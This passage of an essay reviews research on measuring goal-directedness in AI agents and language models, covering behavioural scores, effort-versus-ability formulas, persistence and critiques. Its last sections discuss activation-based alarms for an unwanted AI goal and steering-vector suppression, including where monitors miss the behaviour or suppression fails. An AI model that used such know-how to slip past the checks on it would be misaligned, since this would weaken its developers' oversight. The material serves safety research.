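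In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this into a score. They find the β that best predicts an agent's choices, then measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can move towards some cheese, worth +1, or away from it, worth −1, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. This makes exp(β·value) equal to 2 for moving towards the cheese and 0.5 for moving away, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50 with this β and −0.69 with random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

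If the cheese were worth +2 and its absence −2, the best β would halve, but the score would still be 0.19. Researchers can therefore compare two agents' β values only if both agents' rewards are in the same units.

The score measures how much evidence there is that an agent pursues a goal, not how hard it tries. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four and scored an agent that acted optimally for each version. Its score fell as the goal got easier, because more behaviours would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of pursuit. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the formula allows a negative β.

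An agent can also value a goal more than another agent does but choose it less consistently. Suppose the log-odds of a detour for the ball are β(*v* − *d*), where *d* is the number of extra steps, each of which loses the agent one point, and *v* is what the ball is worth to the agent in points. One agent has *v* = 6 and β = 2, and another has *v* = 10 and β = 0.5. The first makes a five-step detour 88% of the time and a ten-step detour almost never, while the second makes them 92% and 50% of the time. The second agent will go further for the ball despite its lower β. Here *v* is a switching point, like the prize at which the language model began to gamble, and β is the steepness of the change around it. A researcher needs choices at several distances to estimate both.

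### Separating effort from ability

A low β can also come from incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and given how well the model measures blocks, it should average 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random picking.

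Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing it on the parts of a task separately. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. They then simulated the whole task with errors drawn from those tests. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers while some of its actions went wrong at random.

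Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor pair of towers anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but left them well below what its abilities allowed.

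The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when the researchers counted measurements or made a partly built tower collapse and recorded how high the models rebuilt it. So the formula seems to measure something fairly stable about a model, at least when it stacks blocks.

The formula assumes that models do their best on the separate parts. A model that took one careless measurement per block in both tests would score 1, because the researchers would mistake its lack of effort for a lack of skill. The formula also covers only the goal in the prompt. A goal the model learned in training, such as finishing quickly, could lower the score even if the model pursued that goal hard.

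An agent's persistence depends on its control software as well as its network. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep working until an outside check confirms that they have produced the requested number of distinct, valid items. On one kind of task, agents never succeeded with standard control software but succeeded in 25% to 50% of cases with software that tracked the remaining work. Measuring the network's activations alone would not reveal that difference.

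An agent that persists longer can also achieve less. In a fishing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players had to decide when to give up on one net and start filling another. GPT-5 stuck with its current net for longer than people did and filled fewer nets on average, although it was as good as people at choosing a new one. A forecast of how hard an agent will try therefore has to specify whether it concerns the time the agent spends on a goal or its chance of reaching that goal.

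### Are goals there to be measured?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Their main objection to behavioural measures is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a researcher has to choose one before calculating a score. They also point out that a single-agent model leaves out other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away may be bluffing.

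MacDermott and colleagues largely concede the first point, saying that their score depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. This dependence weakens a claim about what the mouse really wants more than it weakens a forecast of what the mouse will do. "Wants cheese" and "wants food" predict the same moves in a maze that contains only cheese, but a researcher can make the predictions differ by adding bread.

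Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks. They criticise, among others, Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which they say trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from activations. They argue that different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the network, as when a mouse that gets cheese is actually searching for something yellow.

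To support the first of these arguments, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then tested whether a second classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. From this, they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The networks only sorted points, so it is a stretch to call their tasks goals. More importantly, the classifier had to find a code common to many separately trained networks, but different units can do the same job in different networks. For example, the ten units of a hidden layer can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders without changing what the network computes. A classifier that reads raw weights in a fixed order could easily fail even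 if every network encoded its task clearly.

Steering and clamping avoid this problem because the researcher changes the activations of one network whose weights stay fixed. For example, raising channel 55 in the maze agent's network would have the same effect on that agent even if another network used a different channel for cheese, or none.

The critique is stronger against attempts to apply results from one network to another. If two networks implement a goal differently, a response curve measured in the first is little help in predicting how the second will behave. The argument about yellow things also holds, because a researcher can measure exactly how cheese-seeking rises with a signal and still not know whether the signal represents cheese or yellow.

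### A better description of a goal is not a stronger goal

Researchers can also vary the information an agent receives about its goal. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* did this with simulated robots that had to reach given places in a maze. Each robot received its goal as a list of the exact walking distances to it from up to 256 landmarks. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to these distances and trained new agents at each noise level.

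The corruption made little difference. In the large maze that they studied most closely, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the uncorrupted result in all sixteen corrupted settings, and none of the differences was statistically clear. At the strongest setting of one type of noise, the list tended to rank distant goals in reverse order. With one of the two training methods, agents given purely random numbers for each goal succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for those given exact distances.

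The study varied how accurately the numbers describe the goal's position, which is the quality of the representation. It did not vary strength, the size of the signal that makes the agent pursue the goal, so this result is not evidence that a goal representation has no graded influence on behaviour. Because each agent trained with its own version of the list, it could learn to use any numbers that differed between goals.

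To test the effect of a goal representation's strength, a researcher would have to change the size of a signal inside one trained agent without retraining it. Scaling the list of distances wouldn't work, because halving every distance could make the goal look nearer or turn it into a different place, and neither is the same as weakening the agent's drive to reach it.

The results are more useful as a warning about judging how hard an agent tries by how often it succeeds. When the researchers attached the same kind of random code to the agent's position instead of to the goal, agents succeeded more than twice as often. They had apparently been failing because they couldn't tell their possible positions apart well enough.

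### Watching for an unwanted goal

Suppose developers want an alarm that sounds before the chance of an unwanted action exceeds 1%. At 1%, the log-odds are −4.6, so the alarm has to sound when the reading is 4.6/*a* below the midpoint, where *a* is the slope. If the slope is 20, as it might be for something close to a switch, that is about a quarter of a unit. If the slope is 1, it is 4.6 units, and the reading might look harmless. When influence is graded, the alarm therefore has to sound well before the steep part of the curve, and it will often sound when no unwanted action follows.

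Low readings also matter when an agent has many opportunities to act. With a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 5, a reading of 2 gives a 5% chance of the unwanted action. An agent with 100 independent opportunities at that reading would take the action at least once in 99% of runs. If the influence instead switched on only at a reading of 5, the agent would never take the action at a reading of 2.

An alarm also depends on the midpoint staying the same across settings. If the unwanted behaviour had a slope of 1 and the midpoints that Pinto measured for Qwen2.5-7B, developers who calibrated the alarm in chat would set it at 28.4. In the agent setting, the behaviour would already occur more than 99.9% of the time at that reading. Since nobody can yet predict such shifts, developers would have to measure the curve in the setting where the agent will work.

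### Partly suppressing it

Developers may try to weaken an unwanted goal instead of only watching it, for example by subtracting a steering vector. If the influence is graded and the subtraction lowers the log-odds by 3, the result depends on where the agent started:

| Chance of pursuit before | Chance of pursuit after |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

The odds fall by the same factor of 20 in every row. The subtraction would seem useless in a test where the agent almost always pursues the goal, but nearly a complete fix in the last row. Even in the last row, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would pursue the goal at least once in about 42% of runs. If the influence were a switch, partial suppression would do nothing until it crossed the threshold and would then remove the behaviour entirely.

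Suppression can also fail because the network has other sources for the same goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model seems to re-read its task from the prompt as it works rather than carry a single stored goal forward. When they changed what the 250 heads read from the task description, and kept that change for every later token, the model switched to a different job about 94% of the time. Suppressing a goal at only one token might therefore have little lasting effect if the model can recover the goal from the prompt at the next.

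To tell whether subtracting a goal vector has weakened the goal, developers would need to check behaviour, for example by measuring the longest detour the agent makes for the target before and after the subtraction. They can't rely on the reading along that vector's direction, because the subtraction lowers it automatically, whether or not the agent pursues the goal any less.
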